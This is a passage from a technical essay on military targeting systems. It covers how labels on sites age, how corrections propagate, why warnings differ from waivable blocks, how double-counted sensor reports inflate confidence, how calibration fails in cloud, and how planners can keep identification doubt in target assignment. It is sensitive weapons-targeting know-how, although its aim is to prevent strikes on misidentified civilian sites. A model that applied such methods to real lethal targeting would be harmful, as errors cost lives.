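After seven years, a program that uses the average rate displays a 79% chance that an edge building's label is correct, when the label is more likely wrong than right. The label would therefore pass the Norwegian test of "more likely than not", which it should fail. The same average makes analysts recheck runways sooner than necessary, which leaves less time for the buildings that need rechecking.

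To estimate how often sites of one type change, analysts can draw a random sample of them and compare old images with new ones. If they follow 200 sites for five years and find 30 changes, the estimated rate is 30 per 1,000 site-years, or 3% a year. The sample has to be random because sites that analysts already had a reason to revisit may change more often than the rest. If a smaller sample shows no changes in 100 site-years, the true rate could still be about 3% a year, since a rate that high would produce no changes in roughly one such sample out of twenty. The owner of the limit should therefore use the upper end of the plausible range, and should use a separate rate for wartime.

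**Approval without new evidence** must not reset the clock. Suppose a reviewer approves the 3% site every year after reading only its file. If each approval resets the clock, the display returns to 98% every time, while the real figure falls to 79% by the seventh year. Several such reviews can make a record look better supported than one that nobody has reviewed, which is the danger of the repeated revalidation that Kaine describes.

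Even a new image should not always restore the original 98%, because some changes are hard to see from above, such as a clinic moving into an office block. Suppose new images show no visible change at 90% of unchanged sites and 30% of changed ones. Seeing no change then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the seven-year-old label is correct from 79% to about 92%. To get back to 98%, analysts need a different kind of source, such as a business register or someone who knows the town.

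### Sending a correction to every copy

Lowering confidence in a label as it ages is a crude safeguard that treats all sites of one type alike. A specific report about one site can change the estimate far more. Suppose a site's label was 98% likely to be correct when the last supporting observation was made in 2013. If that probability falls by 3% a year, it is 82% by 2019, or odds of about 4.4 to 1. An analyst then notes that the site looks like a school. If analysts write such notes about 60% of wrongly labelled sites and 1% of correctly labelled ones, the note divides the odds by 60, and the probability that the old label is correct falls to 7%. If the note stays in a separate tool, the display still shows 82%.

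Adding the note to the main record does not correct other records that may already contain the old label. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a speculative newsletter post, suggests how this might have happened at Minab. The whole base would have had one catalogue number in MIDB, with separate entries for buildings inside it, and planners would have copied these into a contingency plan for a war with Iran. If so, someone could have corrected the main entry without changing the plan.

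To prevent this, each derived record should store the number and version of every record it relies on. When someone corrects or disputes a record, the program finds every record that relies on it, directly or through other records, puts each one on hold and notifies its owner. The hold ends when the owner rebuilds the record from the corrected version or withdraws it. The program should not just replace the old label everywhere, since a planner may have drawn other conclusions from it, such as how many people are likely to be nearby.

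Corrections can fail to reach every copy. Suppose one site entry feeds three plans, each plan feeds two lists, and each list goes to two systems, making 12 final copies. If each step passes on a correction 95% of the time, each final copy has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of receiving it. On average, nearly two of the 12 copies would keep the old label.

Each system should therefore also check with the main database that its version is still current whenever it runs the age check, and hold the case if it gets no response. Heavy jamming could put many cases on hold. The owner can let units work from a copy updated within the past day, but a correction may then reach them a day late.

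Neither method finds a note that has no link to the site's record. Every tool that lets analysts comment on a place needs to use the same identifier for that place and send disputes to the evidence record. Secrecy is an obstacle, because the analyst's source may be more highly classified than the target database. But the tool can pass on only that a dispute is open and which office to contact, which is enough to put the record on hold.

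### Warnings and blocks

At Minab, the databases reportedly warned that the information was old. A user can dismiss a warning and continue, whereas a block stops the case until someone supplies new evidence or a named officer signs a waiver.

Suppose a list contains 400 sites with outdated records, and 20 of them have changed function. An analyst takes 30 minutes to recheck a site and always finds any change. Officers dismiss 90% of warnings, but they waive only 10% of blocks because each waiver requires a signature. They cannot tell which sites have changed, so changed sites are as common among the ones they skip as among the ones that get rechecked.

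| | Warning | Block with waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that proceed without a new look | 360 | 40 |
| Changed sites among them | 18 | 2 |
| Sites that get a new look | 40 | 360 |
| Analysts' time | 20 hours | 180 hours |
| Looks that find no change | 38 | 342 |

The block prevents 16 more errors and requires 160 more hours of work, or ten hours per error prevented. Eighteen analysts would need ten hours to clear the whole backlog. During that time, some real military sites stay on hold.

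Delaying a strike to recheck the intelligence often does less harm than it seems when the target is a fixed site, because the building will still be there tomorrow. A mobile launcher may not be, so it made sense for analysts to update launchers first. But that was no reason to strike fixed sites before anyone had updated them, and commanders could have left those sites off the first day's list. The senators also point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so some of the checks could have begun earlier. Striking a base becomes more urgent if ships or aircraft are about to leave it, but whoever is watching them can also look at the building next door.

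The weak point of this comparison is the assumption that officers would waive only 10% of blocks. Minab is only one case, and commanders who bypassed warnings in a hurry might have signed waivers in a hurry too. Adding a site to the list already required a senior officer's approval. If officers waive 90% of the blocks, strikes on 18 changed sites go ahead, the same number as with warnings, and the only benefit is a record of who signed the waivers.

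The design of the waiver can make this less likely. Each waiver should cover one site, so that nobody can clear 400 sites with one click, and should show the signer the date of the last observation and any open dispute. The officer then has to sign a statement such as "nobody has looked at this building for seven years". Someone outside the unit should receive the daily count of waivers, so that they can ask why if it jumps.

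Some conditions should not be waivable. The sample wartime requirement calls for two observations no more than six days old and forbids waivers when reports conflict. The December images of Minab would have been far too old to meet it. If the official record had listed the 2019 note as an open dispute, no officer could have waived that dispute.

Warnings are still useful before a block takes effect. If analysts are warned a month before a record reaches its age limit, they can schedule a new image and spread the work out. Without warnings, hundreds of records may expire unnoticed in peacetime and all be blocked on the first day of a war, when commanders have the strongest motive to waive the blocks.

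## Combining sensor reports without creating false confidence

Even fresh observations can mislead if software counts one of them several times. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be an A or something else, and three reports of "A" arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:1 to 64:1, a 98.5% chance of an A. If all three repeat one observation, the odds should rise only to 4:1, or 80%. Software that treats the repeats as independent would then show a 1.5% chance of a mistake when the actual chance is 20%, about thirteen times as high.

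### How one observation becomes several

In a swarm, relaying messages is enough to create false confidence. Suppose drone 1 photographs a contact and sends its result to drones 2 and 3, which pass it on without observing the contact themselves. A fourth drone then receives the same result from all three, although it comes from a single photograph. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives the formula that such a receiver might naively use, which multiplies its neighbours' probabilities together, and marks it "WRONG!".

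Messages that travel in a loop cause larger errors. Suppose drone 1 has seen the contact and holds odds of 4:1, while drone 2 has seen nothing and holds 1:1. Drone 1 sends its odds to drone 2, which multiplies them by its own and gets 4:1. Drone 2 sends this back, and drone 1 multiplies again and gets 16:1. Two more messages bring drone 2 to 64:1 and drone 1 to 1,024:1, a 99.9% chance of an A, although the drones have made no new observations. Engineers call this "data incest" or "rumor propagation", according to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019).

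Position estimates can become overconfident in the same way. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulates a car and a truck that both track a van near a junction and exchange their estimates. The simulation first uses naive fusion, which treats the estimates as independent. The car's estimate was fairly good at the start, but repeated exchanges shrank its calculated uncertainty so much that new measurements hardly changed it, and it overshot when the van turned. This is one simulated example, though Forsling and colleagues call the result typical.

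Machines can also share errors without exchanging a message. Two trackers that follow the same vehicle may both predict that it will drive straight on, so both are wrong in the same direction when it turns. And if every drone runs the same model, a shape that fools one will probably fool the others. Suppose three drones each report "A" for 80% of true As and 20% of everything else. On half of all contacts, the shared model makes them all give the same answer, right or wrong. On the other half, they err independently. The likelihood ratio of three "A" reports is then

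(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³) ≈ 6.3

instead of 64, and the chance of an A is 86%. Even if the model ties their answers together on only one contact in ten, the ratio drops to about 20, and the chance of a mistake triples from 1.5% to 4.8%.

Engineers can measure this dependence by testing the drones on the same contacts and comparing their mistakes. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that independence routinely fails in groups of cooperating machines, and that only paired errors recorded at the same moments can reveal this, not each machine's own error rate. If two drones with a 20% error rate were independent, they would both report "A" for about 40 of 1,000 contacts that are not As. If they both do so for 120, then when one wrongly reports "A", the other does too 60% of the time. If the other also agrees 90% of the time when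 one correctly reports "A", its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5.

### Tracing and removing shared evidence

The simplest remedy is to give every original observation an origin tag, a unique number linked to the sensor, the time, the raw image and the model version. A drone that relays or combines reports must send the tags of all the observations behind its result. A receiver that gets three messages tagged "observation 17" then multiplies the odds by 4 only once. The tag includes a link to the raw image because the receiver would otherwise treat a second program's reading of the same image as a report from a new sensor.

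If each message lists the likelihood ratio of every tagged observation, the receiver can rebuild the estimate from the beginning. Often, though, a message contains only the combined odds. The receiver then has to divide out whatever the two senders have in common:

combined odds = odds from sender 1 × odds from sender 2 ÷ odds they share

Senders often rely on the same stored intelligence. Suppose an old database entry puts the odds of an A at 4:1. Two drones start from this entry, and each takes its own look and reports "not A" with a likelihood ratio of ¼, which brings its odds to 1:1. If the receiver multiplies the two drones' odds, it gets 1:1, or a 50% chance of an A. Dividing by the shared 4:1 gives the correct odds of 1:4, or 20%. Counting the old entry twice cancels one of the two new looks, so an outdated label can persist despite new evidence.

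Division works only if the receiver knows what information the senders have in common. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) describes a network of five nodes in which nodes 3 and 4 have both used the estimates from nodes 1 and 2. Node 5 can add the estimates from 3 and 4 and subtract those from 1 and 2, so that each node's information counts once. (Adding and subtracting logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying and dividing odds.) But if the link between nodes 2 and 5 is missing, for example because a radio link was lost, node 5 never receives node 2's estimate separately and can't remove it exactly.

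How easily machines can track what they have already shared also depends on the network's layout. In a tree, where only one path connects any two machines, each linked pair can keep a running record of what it has exchanged, called a channel filter. Tracking is also straightforward when every machine is linked directly to every other. A swarm whose links form and break during a mission will often have neither layout.

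Keeping a full history is possible in principle, but sending it takes up bandwidth. Fifty drones that each make one observation a second produce 30,000 tags in ten minutes. At 16 bytes per tag, a message with the whole history would need nearly half a megabyte, which is a lot for a jammed radio link. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) addresses the same problem for tracking. Each node sends its estimate with a record of the errors that went into it, so that the receiver can work out which errors its own estimate shares. Because the record grows at every time step, the method keeps only the recent part in full and assumes the worst case for the rest, which reduces the data needed but makes the result less precise.

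### When nobody knows what is shared

Some reports will arrive without tags, for instance from an ally's older system. For estimates of position or speed, the standard cautious method is covariance intersection. It uses each estimate's variance, which is its average squared error. A position with a variance of 4 square metres has a typical error of 2 metres. Naive fusion calculates the variance *P* of the combined estimate as

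1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂

whereas covariance intersection uses

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × [*ω* *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *x*₂/*P*₂]

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two estimates, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their variances, and *x* is the combined estimate. The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually sets it to make *P* as small as possible. In two or three dimensions, matrices replace the variances.

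When two estimates each have a variance of 4, naive fusion gives a combined variance of 2, while covariance intersection gives 4 whatever the weight. The actual variance of their average is 2 + 2*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. This is 2 if the errors are independent and 4 if they are identical, so covariance intersection gives the worst-case variance. Forsling and colleagues prove that the method never understates the error, however the two estimates are related, as long as neither input understates its own. It therefore protects against double counting but does not correct a sensor report that understates its own error.

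This caution sacrifices little precision when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures distance well (variance 1) and direction badly (variance 16), while a camera does the opposite. Covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 for both distance and direction. That is twice the 0.94 we could claim if the sensors' errors were independent, but far below the 16 each sensor has for its weaker measurement.

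Covariance intersection understates precision most when many similar sensors really are independent. Ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 4 square metres, justify a combined variance of 0.4, or a typical error of about 0.6 metres. Covariance intersection still gives a combined variance of 4, so nine of the ten sensors add nothing to the stated precision. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that the method gives the tightest possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, but not necessarily for three or more, so it may be more cautious than necessary with larger groups.

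Engineers can recover some of the loss if they know partly how the errors are related. If they know that 1 of the 4 units of variance is independent sensor noise, averaging two estimates halves that unit and leaves the other 3, for a total of 3.5. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) also uses knowledge of errors common to all the machines, such as those from a vehicle's unpredicted movements.

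A similar rule works for labels. The software raises each report's odds to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. Three reports with odds of 4:1, each raised to the power of one third, give combined odds of 4:1, or 80%. The proof for covariance intersection covers quantities such as position, so the rule for labels is a sensible precaution but doesn't have the same guarantee.

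Suppose the system's owner requires 95% confidence in a label. Three independent reports would together justify 98.5% confidence, but the cautious rule keeps the combined figure at 80%, so the system requests another look unnecessarily. Good origin tags are the better remedy because they distinguish independent reports from copies. The cautious rule should apply only where the tags cannot establish whether reports are independent.

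### When the reports contradict each other

A combined probability can also hide disagreement between sensors. In the earlier example of the contact beside the building, the chance of an A was 50% after the camera's report alone, and 50% again after the radar agreed with the camera and a third sensor disagreed. In the second case, a sensor may be faulty, an enemy may be deceiving one of them, or the sensors may be looking at two different objects.

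Dempster–Shafer theory is a method of combining evidence that can represent both ignorance and conflict. Ordinary probability divides 100% among single labels, but Dempster–Shafer theory also lets a source assign part of its belief to a group of labels. A classifier working from a hazy image might assign 60% to "A" and the remaining 40% to "A, B or something else", without favouring any label within that group.

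Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each belief from one by each belief from the other. Each product goes to the labels the two beliefs have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict. The rule then discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 100%.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this last step can produce absurd results. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy, Neutrosophic Logic, Neutrosophic Set* retells his example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion. Each assigns the remaining 1% to a brain tumour.

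| | Doctor 2: concussion, 0.99 | Doctor 2: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| Doctor 1: tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which assigns 100% certainty to a tumour. If two sensors' reports on a contact were combined this way, the next program would receive a label marked as certain that both sensors had rated very unlikely, with no sign that they had disagreed.

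The result can be defended, because each doctor ruled out the other's diagnosis by giving it a probability of zero. If both are right about that, only the tumour remains. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, reports that the researcher Haenni called the example misleading, but objects that he solved only a modified version of it.

If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, so that neither assigns a zero, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49.7% each and the tumour 0.5%. Sensors should therefore never give a label a probability of exactly zero. But the sources still conflict by 98%, and a program that receives only "about 50–50" cannot distinguish two confident sensors that contradict each other from two unsure ones that agree.

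*A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several other rules that keep the conflict visible. The Smets rule leaves the conflict as a separate quantity, which would be 99.99% for the two doctors. Yager's rule moves it to "any of the three". The Dubois–Prade rule assigns each product to the pair of labels in dispute, so "meningitis or concussion" gets 98%. For a contact, the Dubois–Prade result is the most useful of these because "A or B" shows an operator what the next sensor has to distinguish. With any rule, the software should send the conflict figure along with the result, because later programs cannot recover it once the rule has removed it by rescaling.

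The conflict figure from Dempster's rule can be high even when sensors agree. If two sensors both give 50% to A and 50% to B, their reports are identical, but their conflict is 0.5 because half the products pair an A with a B. It is more informative to estimate how often working sensors would disagree. Two sensors that are each right 80% of the time, independently, give different answers about 32% of the time, so one disagreement is unremarkable. If each is right 99% of the time, they should disagree only about 2% of the time, so a disagreement is worth investigating.

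*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that any limit on conflict is arbitrary. For example, a limit of 0.70 would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject one at 0.7001, though the two barely differ. The objection is fair if the limit decides whether a result is true. It matters less if the limit only triggers a review, especially if the software reports the conflict figure whether or not it exceeds the limit, so that a person can see that 0.6999 was just under it.

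### Whether a stated 90% means 90%

All these calculations assume that the classifier is right as often as its percentages indicate. A neural network gives each label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. The formula does not ensure that those percentages match observed frequencies. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, which showed that modern networks are often overconfident.

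To check calibration, engineers run the classifier on contacts whose identity they know and group the results by stated confidence. A reliability diagram plots each group's average confidence against the share that proved correct. In a well-calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. Here is a made-up test of 1,000 contacts:

| Average stated confidence | Contacts | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
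| 95% | 500 | 430 (86%) | 9 points |
| 75% | 300 | 201 (67%) | 8 points |
| 55% | 200 | 104 (52%) | 3 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of contacts, or 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.5 points. It depends on how engineers group the contacts and can be substantially biased, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not.

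The Brier score, for which lower is better, also penalizes a program that is calibrated but uninformative, such as the earlier one that gave every contact a 30% chance of being an A. If 30 of 100 contacts are As, that program scores 0.21. Another program gives 30 of the contacts a 90% chance of being an A, and 27 of them are. It gives the other 70 about a 4% chance, and 3 of them are. This program is just as well calibrated but scores 0.06.

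**Temperature scaling** is the usual correction for overconfidence. The software divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the labels. With two labels, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a stated 95% (odds of 19:1) becomes √19:1, or about 81%. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training.

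This works well in familiar conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it cut the calibration error of one standard image classifier from 4.16% to 1.14%. It may work less well where experts disagree about the right label, a problem that *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examines.

A classifier's percentage also reflects the mix of objects in its training data, so the fusion software should divide out the training odds before combining the report with anything else. An output of 80% for A corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If half the training objects were As, the likelihood ratio is 4 ÷ 1 = 4. If 80% of them were As, the ratio is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the report adds no evidence.

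#### When conditions change

A calibration temperature that engineers fitted in clear weather may be nearly useless in cloud. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels of severity. On clean pictures, the models were right about 84% of the time, with an average calibration error of 3 to 4 points. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, where calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 points. Nearly all the models became overconfident.

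Temperature scaling didn't help. At the middle level of cloud, the models trained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat, though it worsened calibration for one model in the heaviest cloud. A more elaborate statistical method roughly halved the error in severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

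A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the model that was best calibrated on clean pictures, because that ranking barely predicted the ranking in cloud. Models trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than general-purpose ones under all three kinds of damage.

The exact figures may not carry over to a military system, because the damage was artificial and Lehmann and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of each fixed model. The direction of the error probably will carry over, since it appeared in nearly every model and under cloud, noise and blur.

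*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify items by their links to other items, and finds that a confidence correction fitted on old data stays tuned to the old conditions. More elaborate corrections, with a separate adjustment for each item, fail in the same direction. The best setting for the correction, called its temperature, can be predicted quite accurately from the size of the change in conditions, but that size is seldom available to a system in the field. Temperature scaling also can't change which label ranks first. With two labels, it can never lower the leading label's probability below 50%, even if that label is usually wrong in haze.

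If a new mission involves the same conditions as earlier tests but in different proportions, engineers can estimate a classifier's accuracy by reweighting the old results. The classifier in the earlier example was right 95% of the time on open ground and 70% in towns, or 90% overall when a fifth of the contacts were in towns. If four fifths of the contacts on the next mission are in towns, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. Reweighting can't provide an estimate for a mission in snow if nobody has tested the classifier in snow.

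Engineers should therefore make a separate reliability diagram for each condition, such as haze, night or towns, and the software should use the matching likelihood ratio. If, in haze, the camera reports "A" for 60% of true As and 40% of everything else, its ratio is 1.5 instead of 4. Three such reports then give at most 77%, where the clear-weather ratio would give 98.5%. The true figure may be lower, because haze degrades every camera at once and makes their errors less independent.

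### What the fused estimate must contain

A single label with a percentage cannot show any of this. Kayser and Pletsch observe that sensor fusion can reduce a user's mental workload but also make the information harder to understand and validate. The fused estimate needs at least the following fields so that people can check it. The example is again the contact beside the building, which the camera and radar report as an A while the third sensor disagrees. It assumes that the "radar" report was a second reading of the camera's image and that there was haze.

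| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Labels and probabilities | A 16%, B 51%, something else 13%, unknown 20% |
| Conflict | Camera reports A, third sensor does not; in tested conditions, such sensors disagree 32% of the time |
| Origins | One database entry; one camera image, read by two programs; one scan by the third sensor, each with its tag and time |
| Calibration | Camera tested in clear weather only; haze at the time of the image |

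Naive fusion gave this contact a 50% chance of being an A. Once the software counts the camera's image only once, the camera and the third sensor cancel out, and the estimate returns to the one based on stored intelligence: 20% A, 64% B and 16% something else. Because nobody has tested the camera in haze, the owner's rule then moves a fifth of each figure to "unknown". The one-fifth share is a judgement, which the owner should replace with a measured figure when test results arrive.

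"Unknown" has to be its own value, separate from "something else" and from a blank field. "Something else" means the contact is neither an A nor a B. "Unknown" means the evidence can't settle which label is right, and a blank may mean only that a program failed. An unfamiliar object should also raise the share assigned to "unknown", if the system can detect that the object is unfamiliar.

Later programs must not spread the unknown share back over the other labels, because that would restore the original 64% for a B and hide the missing test. How they use the share should depend on what they are checking. A program that checks whether the contact might be a forbidden B should add the whole unknown share to B, which gives 71%. A program that requires confidence in an A should add none of it to A, which leaves 16%. If an older program accepts only one label and no percentages, the safe label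 to send for this contact is "unknown".

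## Carrying identification doubt into assignment

Careful fusion is wasted if the planner, the program that performs the assignment step, does not use most of the fusion output. Many planners reduce each contact to a single label or score, which can remove the doubt that the fusion software preserved.

### What a cut-off throws away

Suppose a network marks a contact "confirmed" once its identification probability reaches 90%. It would mark a contact at 91% and another at 99.9% the same way, even though the first identification is ninety times more likely to be wrong (a 9% chance versus 0.1%).

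The missing probabilities also matter when new evidence arrives. If another sensor reports "not an A" with a likelihood ratio of ¼, the probability that the first contact is an A drops from 91% to 72%, while the second contact's drops only from 99.9% to 99.6%. A planner that has stored only "confirmed" for both can't identify which one needs another look.

Ordinary image classifiers have the same problem. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident mistakes go unnoticed. *LProp* (2026) describes a similar problem between language-model agents, where later steps may treat a tentative judgement as reliable if an earlier step passes it on without its uncertainty. A confidence score alone doesn't fully solve this, because later steps also need to know the alternatives, such as a forbidden B. *LProp*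 warns that detailed descriptions take language models a lot of computation to process, but a planner needs only a few numbers per contact.

### How priority can outweigh doubt

Planners often rank contacts by multiplying probability by priority. A contact with a 60% chance of being an A and a priority of 10 scores 6.0, so it outranks one with a 95% chance and a priority of 5, which scores 4.75. The contact at the top of the planner's list therefore has a 40% chance of being misidentified, and the score doesn't show why it ranked first.

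A high enough priority can outweigh any penalty the planner subtracts for doubt. If the planner subtracts 10 times the chance of error, the doubtful contact scores 2.0 and the other 4.25, which is the right order. But if someone raises the doubtful contact's priority to 20, it scores 8.0 and ranks first again.

The remedy is for the planner to exclude any contact below a minimum identification probability, whatever its priority, before ranking the rest. In the table, a contact must have at least a 90% probability of being an A and at most a 5% probability of being a forbidden B.

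| Contact | Chance of an A | Chance of a B | Priority | Probability × priority | Result with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10 | 6.0 | Look again, first in the queue |
| 2 | 95% | 1% | 5 | 4.75 | Goes on to the next check |
| 3 | 91% | 8% | 4 | 3.6 | Look again, second in the queue |
| 4 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | Goes on to the next check |

Contact 3 shows why one limit isn't enough. It passes the minimum for an A but is too likely to be a B. Priority is still useful for deciding which doubtful contact gets a second look first.

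A minimum probability is also a cut-off, but it can remove contacts below it without discarding information about the rest. The remaining contacts should keep their own probabilities instead of a shared label such as "confirmed".

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the general case for using limits rather than penalties when training neural networks. A weighted penalty lets the software sacrifice a requirement for better performance, and someone can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. With a stated limit, anyone can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it is a visible change. The paper also acknowledges two drawbacks. Problems with limits can be harder to solve, and a model that meets a limit on its training data may miss it on new data. The second drawback applies to contacts too, as with the classifier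 that was overconfident in towns.

Robot planners already use this structure. *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) maximises the robots' total reward only among plans that give each task a required probability of completion. That probability concerns finishing the task rather than identifying an object, but the requirement still takes priority over the reward.

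### Assigning nothing and looking again

Some planners have no option to leave a contact alone. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) sets out an assignment problem in which every interceptor must receive exactly one target. Such a rule requires an assignment even if the only contact left is probably harmless.

Changing "exactly one" to "at most one" allows the planner to assign nothing, but it may never do so. If every assignment adds to the plan's score and doing nothing scores zero, even the 60% contact is worth assigning, because it scores 6.0. The planner therefore has to apply the minimum probability and remove the contact before it compares scores. This can leave a real threat unanswered, so the planner should refer an urgent contact to a person as well as hold it.

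Looking again is often better than holding, because it may settle the doubt. *Co-GLANCE* (Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs a drone with a four-legged ground robot. When the drone's detection of a person falls below a confidence limit, the system sends the ground robot for a closer view. When it is unsure which robot to send to a hidden area, it sends both.

Setting the doubtful detections aside cut the error rate for detecting people from 36% to 20%. But the test set had only 30 cases and the system abstained on half of them, so the 20% is based on about 15 detections. The figures also don't show how often the closer view resolved the doubt. The test set for choosing a robot was larger, and there the error rate fell only from 15% to 12.6%, with the system abstaining on about 10% of cases.

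Before taking another look at a contact, the planner can check whether any result could change the decision. Suppose the identification is at 60%, the minimum is 90%, and a new sensor would multiply the odds by 4 if it agreed or divide them by 4 if it disagreed. The probability would become 86% or 27%, so the contact would stay on hold either way. Reaching the minimum would take a more reliable look, or two independent ones that both agree.

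The planner must also count every look, including those that disagree. If a contact is not an A and each independent look has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting one, five looks have a 67% chance of producing at least one "A". A planner that keeps looking until it gets an "A" and discards the other results will eventually approve almost any contact. The owner should limit the time or the number of looks, after which the system holds the contact or refers it.

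Doubt can also grow after an assignment. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) describes robots that compare their actual and expected progress, and lower their estimate of how feasible the task is when they fall behind. A robot gets some time to recover before the planner revises the task. But if new evidence lowers confidence in a contact's identification below the minimum, the planner should suspend the assignment at once.

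### Limits on error and worst-case planning

The 5% limit on forbidden Bs is a chance constraint, a cap on the probability that something goes wrong. According to *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on robot motion, planners usually cap the probability of an unsafe event, such as a collision, at every time step. Most methods assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the robot's motion is linear or nearly linear.

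Chance constraints, which cap the probability of a collision, assume that the estimated probabilities are right. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, warn that an overconfident system can satisfy the cap by its own estimates but exceed it in practice. An underconfident robot may freeze because no route seems safe enough. Extreme underconfidence can also make a robot less careful, an effect called probability dilution. If the robot spreads the probability of a pedestrian's position over a large area, the estimated risk at each spot may fall below the cap, and the robot drives on.

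Splitting a forbidden label into subtypes can also bring it under the cap. Suppose a contact has a 20% chance of being a B, and a more detailed classifier splits B into five subtypes at 4% each. Every subtype is now below the 5% cap, although the chance that the contact is forbidden hasn't changed. The planner should therefore add up the probabilities of all the forbidden labels, and of "unknown", before applying the cap.

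Serfling and colleagues propose a planner that penalizes each route according to its risk and rejects any route above a hard cap. The same combination suits assignment, because the cap blocks the worst cases and the penalty ranks a contact identified with 99.9% confidence above an otherwise equal one at 91%.

If no single probability is trustworthy, the planner can use a range and plan for its worst end. Engineers call this distributionally robust planning when the range is a set of plausible probability distributions. Suppose tests in haze suggest that identifications labelled 93% certain are correct between 85% and 96% of the time. If the required minimum is 90%, the planner uses the 85% figure, which is too low, and requests another look.

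This method assumes that the truth lies within the range. Its drawback is extra caution, which *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) acknowledges for robots. The paths its methods found succeeded in 99–100% of simulated trials, but one of the faster methods failed in some narrow passages. For contacts, the equivalent failure is a needless hold. A range so wide that no contact passes amounts to a ban, which may be the right result for conditions that nobody has tested.

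The system's own actions can also make the range wrong. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who behaves differently when a car speeds up, so data collected in front of a slow car no longer apply. People under an approaching drone may run or hide, which could make them look unlike anyone in the test data. The owner should include close approaches in the tests that set the range.

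### Errors across a whole plan

A plan may be unsafe even if every contact in it passes its own limits. If twenty independent identifications each have a 95% chance of being right, the expected number of errors is one (20 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one error is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). An approver who sees twenty rows marked "95%" may not realise that the list probably contains a mistake.

The planner should therefore show the expected number of errors and limit the chance of any error across the whole plan. If the owner allows a 5% chance of any error among twenty contacts, each identification can have a 0.25% chance of error on average, or 99.75% confidence. This keeps the total within 5% even if the errors are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But few identifications will reach 99.75%, and testers would need about 1,200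 correct results in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low. A smaller plan is often more realistic. At 99% confidence for each contact, the same 5% allowance covers five contacts.

*Extended Version* (2025), a paper on teams of robots, divides a total allowance for failure among hitting an obstacle, hitting another robot, and losing the measurements that robots use to locate each other. An assignment plan could divide its 5% allowance similarly, with 3% for wrong labels, 1% for contacts that have moved, and 1% for outdated records.

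The plan needs both its total limit and the minimum for each contact. A limit on average confidence would be a poor substitute because it can hide a doubtful contact. For example, nineteen contacts at 99.9% and one at 60% average about 98%.

#### When errors arrive together

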